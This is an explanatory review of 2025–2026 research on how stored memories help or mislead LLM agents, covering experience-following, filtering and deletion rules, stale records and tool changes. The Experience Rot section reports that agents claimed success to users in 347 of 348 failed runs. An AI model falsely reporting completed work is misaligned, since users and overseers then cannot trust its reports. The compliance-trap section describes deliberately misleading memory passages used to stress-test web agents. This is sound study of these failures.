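How much an agent can copy depends on what it stores. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) describes three systems that store something other than the raw trajectory. Reflexion (2023) has the model write a comment on a failed attempt and adds that comment to later prompts. ExpeL stores rules, such as "in heavy rain, take the tunnel". Agent Workflow Memory compiles reusable procedures.

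After the van's slow crossing on day 3, a reflection might be "I took the bridge in heavy rain and lost time; try the tunnel next time." A workflow would list the steps: check the rain, check the traffic, choose a route and note the time.

Luo and colleagues warn that reflections on single trajectories accumulate with every task and may still lead an agent to follow old trajectories. Drawing more general lessons can also hurt performance. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite its lessons from correct solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles. Afterwards, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory.

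Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, compared several forms of stored experience on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. For each task, the agent retrieved ten trajectories from a pool of 252 successes, all from an older set-up that worded some commands differently, as if the simulator had once accepted "put mug on desk" but now required "move mug to desk". The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two sizes of the same model.

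| Memory in the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None retrieved | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full trajectories | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Full trajectories with updated commands | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| ExpeL | 15.7 | 66.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 68.7 | 90.3 |
| Reflexion (up to three attempts) | 79.9 | 91.8 |

Updating the commands changed 19 of 877 lines and turned the smaller model's 52-point loss into a gain of about 10 points. The retrieved tasks were the same in both conditions, so the old wording must have caused the loss. The prompt also always included a human-written example. With that example alone, the smaller model solved 72.4% of tasks, but ten examples in the old wording outweighed it.

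The length of the old trajectories mattered less. When Li and colleagues cut them from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000, the smaller model still solved only 23.1% of tasks, though the larger one recovered to 80.6%. A newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, also did worse with the old trajectories, solving 59.7% of tasks instead of 78.4%.

ExpeL did as badly as the raw trajectories, possibly because its original design includes similar past successes alongside the rules it gives the agent. Turning experience into rules therefore does not guarantee that an agent will avoid copying outdated details.

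### Experience-following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, named the general tendency "experience-following". When a task's input closely resembles the input in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the record's output. This helps when the record is good and causes problems otherwise.

The first version of the paper, by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. EHRAgent answered 2,392 questions about hospital patients. AgentDriver planned a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic scenes, using one retrieved record each time. It succeeded if its path averaged no more than 2.5 metres from the reference path. CIC-IoT Agent retrieved three records to identify the type of attack in each of 1,200 samples of network traffic. Each agent started with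 100 or 180 records.

Xiong and colleagues measured similarity between EHRAgent's outputs by running a plagiarism detector on the new code and the code in the retrieved record. As each agent worked through its tasks, the running averages of input and output similarity rose together. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two larger models, showed the same pattern on the driving task.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent with no memory would still send its van through the tunnel on two equally wet mornings. Two running averages that both rise as the store fills will also correlate, whatever makes them rise.

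The researchers' interventions are more convincing. In one, they kept the driving scenes the agent retrieved but replaced the stored paths with the reference paths, and the success rate changed immediately. In another, they added random errors to the paths in the initial store, and performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added no records of its own. Neither intervention changed the scenes or their similarity scores, so the stored paths must have affected what the agent did.

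### Which records to add

If agents follow their records, the rule for adding records will affect their later behaviour. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules. The first adds nothing, so the store stays fixed. The second adds every task with the agent's output, right or wrong. The third, a coarse filter, uses a language model to judge whether the output is good enough to keep. The fourth, a strict filter, simulates a human reviewer by comparing the output with the known answer.

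The revised paper adds a synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden linear function, which lets the researchers measure each error exactly. It also tests three coarse filters of increasing quality. Ida (2026) gives the revised success rates as percentages in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a research reading group.

| Rule for adding records | Synthetic | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
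|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Store everything | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Coarse: GPT-4o-mini | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Coarse: GPT-4.1-mini | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Coarse: GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
| Strict | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

(The synthetic agent's filters are error thresholds, not language models.)

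Storing everything was the worst rule for all four agents, and the strict filter was the best. The 2025 results for the health-records agent were almost the same, with 16.89% for a fixed store, 13.04% for storing everything and 38.86% for the strict filter. For the network agent, though, the choice of rule made almost no difference in the 2025 version, where every rule scored between 60.00% and 63.33%. The network figures differ too much between versions to be a precise measure of the benefit.

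Better filters generally helped, but on network attacks GPT-4.1-mini did worse as a filter than GPT-4o-mini, and the agent performed worse than it did with a fixed store. The researchers needed 300 examples with known answers for each task to fine-tune the best coarse filter. Ida points out that getting these examples may take a lot of work where correctness is hard to define.

A store can be useful even when most of its records are wrong. In the 2025 health-records experiment, the coarse filter kept a record whenever the agent signalled that it had finished. The agent added about 1,780 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the additions were wrong. Its accuracy was still 31.35%, nearly double that of the fixed store. Code with a wrong final answer may still show the model which tables to use or how to write a query that runs. When the agent stored everything,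 about 87% of the additions were wrong, and accuracy fell below that of the fixed store.

Storing too many records can also hurt an agent's performance. *LifeMem* (2026) reports severe negative transfer in Synapse, a system that retrieves past trajectories, and attributes it to the store becoming cluttered as tasks accumulate, so that retrieval returns irrelevant trajectories.

### How errors spread

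Error propagation occurs when an agent retrieves a faulty output, repeats the fault and stores the result, which later tasks may then copy. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks when its retrieved record is correct and 20% when it is wrong. If a share *f* of the store is correct and retrieval picks records at random, the agent's success rate is

$$0.2+0.5f.$$

An agent that starts with only correct records solves 70% of its tasks. If it stores everything, 30% of its first additions are wrong. These wrong records lower its success rate, so more of its later additions are wrong too. The decline stops when the share of correct records, *f*, equals the success rate, 0.2 + 0.5*f*. This happens at *f* = 0.4, when the agent solves only 40% of its tasks.

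A coarse filter that accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones would stop the decline at 56% success, with 72% of the store correct. A perfect filter would keep success at 70%. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the strict filter raised success, probably because a growing store contains closer matches for each new task, an effect this calculation leaves out.

They measured the effect on the driving agent by comparing its performance with each store to its performance with the store that contained reference paths. The gap widened as the agent worked when it stored everything or used the coarse filter. With the strict filter, the agent started behind but gradually caught up, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better than with the reference paths.

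An agent can learn more from its own outputs than from the reference answers. Ida suggests this is because the reference paths come from human drivers and are not necessarily the best ones. On the synthetic task, where the reference answers are exactly right, the agent never did better with its own records than with those answers.

### Which records to delete

A filter checks a record once, when the agent stores it, but the record's value as an example becomes clear only later. Xiong and colleagues found records whose inputs resembled the current task, but the agent's output was quite different from the stored one. They called this misaligned experience replay and argued that such records give little guidance, leaving the model to rely on its own reasoning. The 2026 version of their paper describes the problem more broadly, as executions that seem correct but are of limited use as experiences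 or even misleading.

Suppose a clinician asks how many patients a ward admitted on Monday, and the agent's code counts admissions. If nobody was admitted twice that day, the answer is right and even the strict filter keeps the code. The same code will count many patients more than once if the next question covers a whole year.

The researchers tested two deletion rules. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved lately. For EHRAgent, that meant records with no retrievals in the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion judges a record by the tasks in which the agent used it. If the agent has retrieved record *i* a total of *F*ᵢ times and Φₘ is the score of the *m*-th of those tasks, the rule deletes the record when

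$$F_i>n\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{F_i}\sum_{m=1}^{F_i}\Phi_m\le\beta.$$

With the strict filter, EHRAgent used *n* = 5 and β = 0.7. The filter would delete a record that contributed to six tasks, four of them successful, because its average of 0.67 is below β. This is a demanding standard for an agent that solves about 40% of its tasks, but it applied only to records the agent had used often, and the store shrank by less than a quarter.

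A combined rule removes a record that fails either test. The 2025 paper's formula would require it to fail both, but the combined rule left smaller stores than periodic deletion alone, which is possible only if failing one test is enough. Ida's slides also use "either". The table shows success rates from the 2025 version, which used the same filter to decide which records to add and which to delete.

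| Deletion rule | Health, coarse | Health, strict | Driving, coarse | Driving, strict | Network, coarse | Network, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 50.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| Periodic | 30.3 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| History-based | 32.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Combined | 29.5 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 63.5 |

With the strict filter, history-based deletion improved all three agents. The combined rule cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and raised its accuracy by four points. Even with a limit of 100 records, the size of the original store, the agent did much better than with the fixed store.

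With the coarse filter, history-based deletion made two of the three agents worse. The network agent lost 7.6 points, although its final store was slightly larger than without deletion (1,115 records instead of 1,083). Too few records can't explain the loss, so the rule must have changed which records were kept. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the language model evaluated outputs incorrectly and removed useful examples. A weak filter can do more damage when it is used for deletion as well as addition, because it then removes good records as well as letting bad ones in.

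The revised results for the strict filter are similar for the three original agents, but on the synthetic task every deletion rule reduced success by 1.2 to 4.4 points. The 2026 version describes the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored records. These labels require no extra reviews if the agent already finds out whether each task succeeded. For EHRAgent, they are imprecise in the same way as MemRL's estimates, because four records share each prompt. Deleting a record also does not remove any rule the agent has already drawn from it.

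### Tasks in a different order

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when the kind of task changes over time. They embedded each health-records question and driving scene, sorted them into three clusters of similar tasks, and gave the agent one cluster after another. When the agent moved to a new cluster, its latest records came from a different kind of task.

The success rates of agents with a strict filter generally stayed close to those of the combined deletion rule on tasks in the usual order, and the driving agent with strict addition and no deletion did better. On health records, history-based deletion alone did worse than the combined rule, so the researchers suggested that deleting rarely used records helps when tasks change.

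This is a change in *d*₀, the distribution of starting situations. The effects of actions and the criterion for a correct answer stay the same. Code that correctly counted patients in the first cluster would still count them correctly in the third, because the database had not changed. If the hospital had renamed a database column, every stored query that used the old name would have become outdated, but the test did not measure how the agent would handle such a change.

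The change in tasks was also fairly gentle. Each cluster probably contained hundreds of tasks, so the agent had time to collect relevant records, and it kept only those that matched the known answers. Xiong and colleagues did not use the reordered tasks to test the agents that stored everything or filtered coarsely. Their results suggest that a well-filtered store can adapt to new kinds of task, but they don't show how an ordinary store would do.

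### The compliance trap

Xiong and colleagues' agents mostly produce one output per task. An agent using a website takes many steps, so it could in principle notice that a recalled instruction is wrong and change course. Chen and colleagues divide a memory's influence into three stages: entry, when the agent's action first changes; propagation, when that change continues through later steps; and recovery, when the agent returns to a path that can complete the task.

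The experiment used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The researchers wrote the memories by hand as passages of advice, about 600 characters each, on what to do and what to avoid. One task was to add a product review. The helpful passage pointed to the product's page, while the conflicting passage pointed to the "My Reviews" section of the account and included a warning that the form on the product page often failed to load. Both passages referred to real parts of the site.

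Each agent attempted every task once without memory and again with a passage, starting from the same state. Some runs showed the passage only at the first step and others at every step. To decide whether the agent had complied, a language model compared its first action with the passage's recommendation and with its first action in the memory-free run. For the set *C* of tasks on which the agent complied, the average damage is

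$$\mathrm{DPC}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\left(y_i^0-y_i^c\right),$$

where *y*⁰ is 1 if the agent solved the task without memory and 0 otherwise, and *yᶜ* is the same for the run with the conflicting passage. The comparison uses the same tasks on both sides, so it doesn't matter if agents tend to comply on harder ones. These are the results when the passage was visible at every step.

| Model | Complied | Solved without memory | Solved with passage | Damage in points (95% interval) |
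|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The models complied about equally often, between 63% and 72% of the time. Their success rates after complying were all low, so performance generally fell most for the models that had solved the most tasks without memory. Chen and colleagues call this the compliance trap.

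Only the intervals for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B exclude zero. The counts behind the percentages are small. Gemma-4-E4B's damage of 2.1 points is a net loss of one task out of 47, and Qwen3.5-27B's net loss is 13 tasks out of 51. Baseline ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Gemma-4-26B solved more tasks without memory than Qwen3.5-9B but lost less.

The selection of tasks also inflates the effect. The table covers 77 of the 684 WebArena tasks that don't involve maps. Chen and colleagues chose them because showing a passage at the first step had changed the outcome for one of the two Qwen models. The largest loss was in a model whose results had been used to select the tasks. Gemini-3-Flash's results were not used in the selection, so its loss of 18.5 points is better evidence, but these are still tasks on which memory was known to matter.

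Showing Qwen3.5-27B the conflicting passage at every step reduced its success by 20.8 points over all 77 tasks, about 2.4 times the loss from showing it only once. Recovery varied between model families. After departing from the actions they took without memory, the two Qwen models returned to them in only 13% of cases with conflicting passages, compared with 28% and 40% with helpful ones. The two Gemma models returned in just over 30% of cases with conflicting passages, slightly more often than with helpful ones.

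### Tasks with a built-in trap

The researchers built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 web tasks, to avoid choosing tasks by their results. The tasks have a median length of 15 steps, and each has a plausible wrong path. In one task, the agent must refund a customer to a particular destination. A prominent button issues the refund immediately, but the agent has to choose the destination from a menu first. The conflicting passage recommends clicking the button.

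Conflicting passages reduced success by 9.5 to 26.0 points in the four models tested. In runs where the agent's actions had diverged, the intervals for all four models excluded zero. Passages from unrelated tasks changed success by at most 2.6 points, so extra text alone didn't cause the drop. Helpful passages raised success by 25 to 31 points.

However, three of the four models solved just 1.3% of the tasks with the conflicting passages. Their loss is therefore nearly equal to their original success rate, so a stronger model is bound to lose more. Such low success is to be expected when tasks contain traps and the passages lead straight into them. The result shows that models will follow bad advice that looks credible, but not how often an agent's own records would contain such advice.

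Few agents changed their first action on these tasks, because the passages described a whole strategy. The passages influenced agents later, once they reached the part of the site where they could apply the advice. Agents that returned to their earlier pattern of actions often still failed, because they had already submitted the wrong form or closed the wrong window.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the harm from bad advice depended on the advice being easy to carry out and on there being no competing advice. On 32 tasks with a tempting wrong button, Qwen3.5-27B solved 65.6% without memory and 12.5% with the conflicting passage. Replacing the names of buttons and menus in the passage with names that did not exist on the page raised the 12.5% to 40.6%. Keeping the names but adding three passages from other tasks raised it to 31.2%, and making both changes raised it to 62.5%.

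Moving the passage from the system prompt, which holds the agent's general instructions, to the bottom of each page hardly changed the damage. A warning to verify the advice before acting raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 17.2 points with conflicting passages but lowered it by 11.0 points with helpful ones, because the agent became less likely to follow either kind.

Another approach was to let the agent try without memory and show it the helpful passage only if it failed. With this approach, Qwen3.5-27B solved 50.6% of the 77 WebArena tasks, compared with 41.6% when it always had the passage and 40.3% without memory. In practice, such an agent would need to know that it had failed and be able to start again. It could not start again after sending a refund to the wrong account, for example.

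### Ordinary memories on the full benchmark

Before choosing the 77 tasks, Chen and colleagues tested a more realistic set-up on all 684, in which a program retrieved memories from the agents' own runs for each new task. These memories reduced Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 1.9 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 1.7. The effects are much smaller than those of the handwritten conflicting passages, probably because ordinary memory stores mix useful, harmful and redundant advice.

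Raising the relevance threshold did not help. With only higher-scoring memories, the smaller model lost 2.3 points, and the larger one went from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 1.7. Neither loss differs reliably from zero, so the stricter threshold may not have made memory harmful, but nothing suggests that it made memory more useful. Any reasonable relevance test would keep the advice to open "My Reviews" for a task about writing a review.

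*Memory Transfer Learning* reports similarly disappointing results for coding agents that used memories from other kinds of task. In one version, a language model chose the three it judged most helpful from 20 retrieved memories, and in another it rewrote memories to suit the new task. Both did worse than taking the memories with the most similar embeddings. The paper's explanation is that it's hard to tell before a task begins what the agent will need to know several steps later.

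## Stale memories: the world has changed since the record was made

The conflicting passages that Chen and colleagues wrote for their experiments were bad advice from the start, but a record can also be good advice at first and become bad later. For example, the van's 22-minute bridge crossing on day 6 is no longer a good guide once repairs close a lane.

A stale memory is a record that was correct when the agent wrote it but no longer is. The row for day 6 remains an accurate account of day 6, so "correct" here refers to what the row implies about a crossing today. If the agent had mistyped 22 minutes as 12, the record would have been wrong from the start, regardless of the repairs. A filter that compares new records with known answers can catch the typing error, but it will pass every record that later goes stale, because it was correct when checked. Age is a reason to suspect staleness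 but not typing errors. A stale record can also become correct again when the lane reopens.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, give an exact test for agents that cross a frozen lake with a stored map. Let *h* be 1 for a hole and 0 for safe ice. If the map lists square *p*ᵢ as type *c*ᵢ, and *g*ₜ(*p*ᵢ) is its type now, the entry is stale when

$$h(c_i)\neq h\big(g_t(p_i)\big).$$

Every entry in their maps was right at first, so any mismatch must come from a change. Yin and Du's stricter test compares whole distributions of outcomes. It would mark the day 6 record as out of date if the crossing slowed from 22 minutes to 23, although the van should probably still take the bridge.

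### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that on any day there is a probability of 0.02 that something happens to make a record about the bridge useless. A record that is *n* days old is then still valid with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.55 after 30 days. Suppose also that acting on a stale record costs 40 minutes, and that the agent can check with the bridge operator in 2 minutes. Without a check, the expected loss is

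$$40\,(1-0.98^n).$$

That comes to 0.8 minutes on the first day, 1.6 on the second and 2.4 on the third, so from the third day a check saves more time than it takes, on average. This assumes that a check always reveals the change and saves the whole 40 minutes. If it revealed only half of all changes, it would save time overall only from the sixth day.

A record's age is the number of days since the agent last confirmed it. Each drive over the bridge checks the record, because the agent sees how long the trip takes. A record used every day therefore never becomes old, as long as the agent can tell when the record is wrong.

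*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) adds a third option of ignoring the record and solving the problem again. Suppose planning a route from scratch takes 5 minutes. If the record is stale with probability *p*, trusting it takes 40*p* minutes on average and checking it takes 2 + 5*p*. The agent should trust the record for two days, check it from day 3 to day 45, and plan from scratch after that.

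The same paper describes an agent that looks up a friend's payment address, sends money and stores the address. If a stranger later takes over the address, the agent's next payment goes to them. When a mistake is as bad as losing 400 minutes, a two-minute check is worthwhile on the first day.

### How much history to average

Conditions can also change gradually. Suppose the bridge gets 0.5 minutes slower with each new record, while single crossings vary around the current average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The agent estimates the average time for the next crossing from its last *n* records. Chance variation contributes 100/*n* to the expected squared error. But those records are on average (*n* + 1)/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the truth, and the total is

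$$E(n)=\frac{100}{n}+\left(0.5\times\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

| Records averaged | Expected squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.3 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 63.4 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 638.6 | 25.3 |

Averaging nine records gives the smallest error. Averaging 100 gives a far larger error than using only the latest crossing, and almost all of that error is in one direction because the agent still expects the bridge to be as fast as it used to be.

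The running average in Pritzel and colleagues' method behaves the same way, and with α = 0.2 its expected squared error is also 17.4. With α = 0.01, which gave the steadiest estimate for an unchanging bridge, it would eventually lag by 50 minutes.

The best number of records to average depends on the kind of drift. If each change of 0.5 minutes were equally likely to go up or down, many would cancel out, and the agent would do best to average about 35 records. A similarity search that ignores dates doesn't control how old the records are, so it may return nine crossings from last week or nine from last year.

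### A tool that changes without notice

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what agents do when a tool they have used successfully changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's field for meeting invitees was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The highest priority in the task list was 1 in one version and 4 in the other. Real software also has such differences. For example, the documentation of Todoist, a task manager, and two add-ons that connect agents to it differ on which end of the priority scale is highest.

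After the changes, a service gave the same reply to a request in the old form as to a correct one. The calendar, for example, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no attendees.

Each agent first completed a task, and the researchers discarded failed attempts, so the experience was always correct when the agent gained it. The agent then did a second task of the same kind in the same conversation, either on the same version or on the other one. A third group did only the second task. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, who varied the records in a fixed environment, Xu and colleagues kept the experience fixed and changed the environment. They also recorded whether the agent checked the documentation before making its first change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six models completed correctly.

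| What changed, and where the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number; documentation omits it | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Field or value; documentation only | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Field or value; also in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Meaning of a number; documentation only | 88 | 100 | 42 |

In every row, agents with out-of-date experience did much worse than agents with none, an effect called negative transfer. In the first row, the agents without experience had to guess. They always succeeded when the service numbered January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it numbered January as month 0. The experienced agents had learned the old meaning from the first request, and all of them used it in their first attempt at the second task. Their 23% success rate came entirely from later corrections.

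The third row is the most surprising because the agents had the current tool definition, which lists the fields a tool accepts. The definition listed "guests", but agents still wrote "attendees". Across changes of this type, 69% of first attempts used the old form. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the list and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

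Experience made agents much less likely to check the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it first. At most 6% of experienced agents did so in any condition, whether their experience was valid or not. They also almost never noticed when they had failed. With complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

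Agents with out-of-date experience did worse the more of it they had. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, while agents with valid experience stayed at 97% or above. Ten successes before the change are good evidence that a method worked then, but they give no information about whether it still works.

To test other kinds of memory, the researchers made the second task depend on the first. The first request might introduce two people as "my review panel", and the second might ask for a meeting with the panel. Agents without memory solved 3% to 10% of these tasks. Agents with out-of-date experience solved 47% when that experience was in the conversation, 72% when they had written a memory file, 76% when the system retrieved parts of that file, and 61% when they had saved a reusable script with notes. With valid experience, they solved at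 least 91% in each case. Stale memory therefore lowered the success rate but was still much better than none, because the panel members' names were correct and only the way of entering them was out of date.

A new version number and a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing lowered it to 29%. Agents followed that instruction 98% of the time in the first task but only 4% of the time in the second, perhaps because they treated it as already done. Putting the same instruction at the end of the second request raised success to 99%. However, success was only 25% when the documentation did not explain the numbers, even though all agents read it.

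Xu and colleagues also replaced the agent's own first task with one they wrote, in which the agent checks the stored event before reporting success. Agents copied that step too, and their success rate with out-of-date experience rose from 46% to 88%. Experiments with handwritten memories, such as Chen and colleagues', may therefore measure a different effect from that of an agent's own records.

The services were small, and each change affected only one detail. Every agent ran in the same simple program, without the planning or checking steps that commercial systems may add. The researchers registered most of their predictions in advance for the tests with complete documentation, but not for the tests in the first row.

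### Outdated wording or too much text

In Li and colleagues' household tasks, old trajectories did great harm until the researchers updated the outdated commands in them. But the trajectories also made the prompt very long, which can confuse a model regardless of content, so length may have contributed to the harm. Testing summaries instead would not separate the effects of length and wording, because a summary changes both. Li and colleagues therefore varied length and wording separately, while always retrieving the same trajectories. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

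| Trajectories in the prompt | Tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording, full length | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Old wording, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Current wording, full length | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Current wording, shortened | about 1,500 | 70.9 | 83.6 |

For the smaller model, wording explains nearly all of the difference. Updating the commands added 62 points at full length and 48 in the shortened version, while shortening alone added three points to the old trajectories and took 11 from the updated ones. The result for the larger model is less clear. Shortening the old trajectories recovered 11 points of the 19-point gap between them and the updated ones, and wording made only a three-point difference in short prompts. The shortened versions don't match exactly, because the old one filled its limit with part of a trajectory and the updated one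 mostly kept whole trajectories.

With only a 290-token list of updated commands, the smaller model solved 79.1% of tasks, almost as many as with the full text. The larger model solved 91.8% with the list. Recalled trajectories were useful on these tasks as long as their commands still worked. With fresh trajectories, which needed no updating, the smaller model solved 79.9% of the 134 tasks, ten more than without retrieval.

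### Old notes beside current facts

A system can give the agent current facts along with its old records and leave it to resolve any conflict. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this with four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their 150 such scenarios, the calendar showed a meeting in Room B, a stored note put it in Room A, and the models had to choose a room.

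The three larger models almost never followed an old note when it was unaltered, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. The researchers then made the note look more current, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest followed it 100% of the time.

To find out which feature was responsible, they tested all 16 on-off combinations of four features. A later date raised the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model followed the note by 56 percentage points, compared with 26 for the smallest model. A difference of one day was enough to raise the rate. Removing the label that marked the text as notes added 23 to 39 points, while an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14.

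Preferring the later of two dates is normally sensible, and a separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly. The error is in the date itself. An agent's memory could easily produce such an error if it dated each note by when the note was last rewritten or copied. The van's note on the bridge would then look new every time the agent tidied its files. The useful date is when the agent last observed the bridge.

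When the researchers marked each item with its source and time, accuracy rose from 37% to 90% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% in the largest. The two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. When the researchers removed the stale item beforehand, all four models scored 95% to 100%, but the researchers knew which item to remove, and a memory system would have to work that out.

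Another 150 scenarios included no current information, so it is unsurprising that the models followed the stale value 92% to 100% of the time. All the models were small, and the "calendar" was a line of text in the prompt, so the agent did not need to look it up.

These models resisted a plain stale note, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents copied an old call even though they could see the current definition. This may be because "Room A" and "Room B" openly contradict each other, while an old call is an example to imitate, and an agent has to compare it with the list of fields to notice the error. Neither study tested this explanation.

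### When the agent meets the change itself

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 commands with meaningless names, such as "fn_efc8", and had them learn by trial what each one did. In one setting, seven of the names swapped functions before each new task. The researchers counted stale calls, in which an agent used a name for its former function. Some agents also kept a structured memory of commands and procedures, which they could edit at every step.

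| Model | Stale calls per task, without memory | With memory | Episodes completed, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |

Toh and colleagues conclude that memory generally reduces stale calls. It roughly halved them for two models, made no difference for a third and increased them for a fourth. All four models completed more episodes with memory, although each was tested on only 20. An agent with an editable memory can correct an old name there. Without one, the old name stays unchanged in the agent's context, among the earlier tasks.

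The agents could also have made better use of the outdated list. Suppose an agent needs the command that reads files, which used to be called A. It calls A and gets a directory listing. According to the list, the command for directory listings used to be called B, so the agent calls B next and repeats the lookup with whatever B now does. Because the names had been reassigned in a single cycle, these steps eventually lead to the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for trying names at random. The agents mostly searched exhaustively instead.

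*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes agents playing games that come without instructions. In one game, the control that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and it reverses again on level 6. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent reused the level 4 direction on level 5 and failed at first.

In one run, the agent corrected the direction in its program and carried the correction into level 6, where the direction was wrong again. In the other two runs, it made the direction a parameter, a value set each time the program runs. On level 6 it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The agent that only corrected the value still cleared every level of all 25 games, so the stale direction only led to some extra moves.

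Recording the direction as a parameter, rather than just correcting its value, shows that it can change. The agents never did this in their written notes, which listed the direction as a fact under each level. They also never deleted anything from their notes, so when an agent in another game replaced a correct belief with a wrong one and later restored it, every version remained.

### Expiry and revocation

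The simplest remedy is to delete records at a fixed age, which is useful when the agent has no way to check them. Suppose that a record about the bridge saves 10 minutes when it is valid and wastes 40 when it is stale. The record is worth using only while the probability that it is valid is above 0.8, which at the earlier rate of change means for 11 days. About four in five of the records deleted at that age are still valid. If the bridge closes the day after a crossing, however, the agent keeps using the record of that crossing for ten more days.

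*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling stored records in a simulation where an agent learns which software tool works for each type of file. In one phase, the right tool changed without warning. An agent that kept every record succeeded in 21.0% of tasks in that phase, while an agent with no memory succeeded in 30.9%. Ranking records by recency also gave about 21%, because the most recent success still involved the old tool.

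Overwriting old records did not help either, because the agent replaced a record only when it found a new success, and it didn't find one while it kept using the old tool.

TEPA learns from failures too. It gives each record a key for what it is about, such as "read a CSV file", and a value, such as the tool that worked. Later outcomes under the same key either support the record or conflict with it. After *s* supporting and *f* conflicting outcomes, its estimated validity is

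$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The system revokes a record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. Revoked records go into an archive that ordinary retrieval ignores. The recent success rate is essential because a record with ten successes would need 25 failures to bring *q* below 0.3. If the recent rate covered only the last three outcomes, two failures among them would be enough to revoke the record.

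With this rule, the agent succeeded in 95.0% of tasks after the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts. Without revocation, the same system succeeded in only 21.1%. The results were almost identical when the tools processed real files. However, a simple program rather than a language model chose the actions in these tests, so they show that the bookkeeping works for an agent that reliably follows its records.

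The gain over having no memory also depends on the task. In a simulation of changing user preferences, a version that tested records before activating them reached 87.2% after the reversal, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. Over the whole simulation, the two did not differ significantly.

The researchers give a condition for when keeping every record is worse than having no memory. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval returns a stale record, η the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* the gain in success from records that are still current. Memory does harm when

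$$\xi\eta>b.$$

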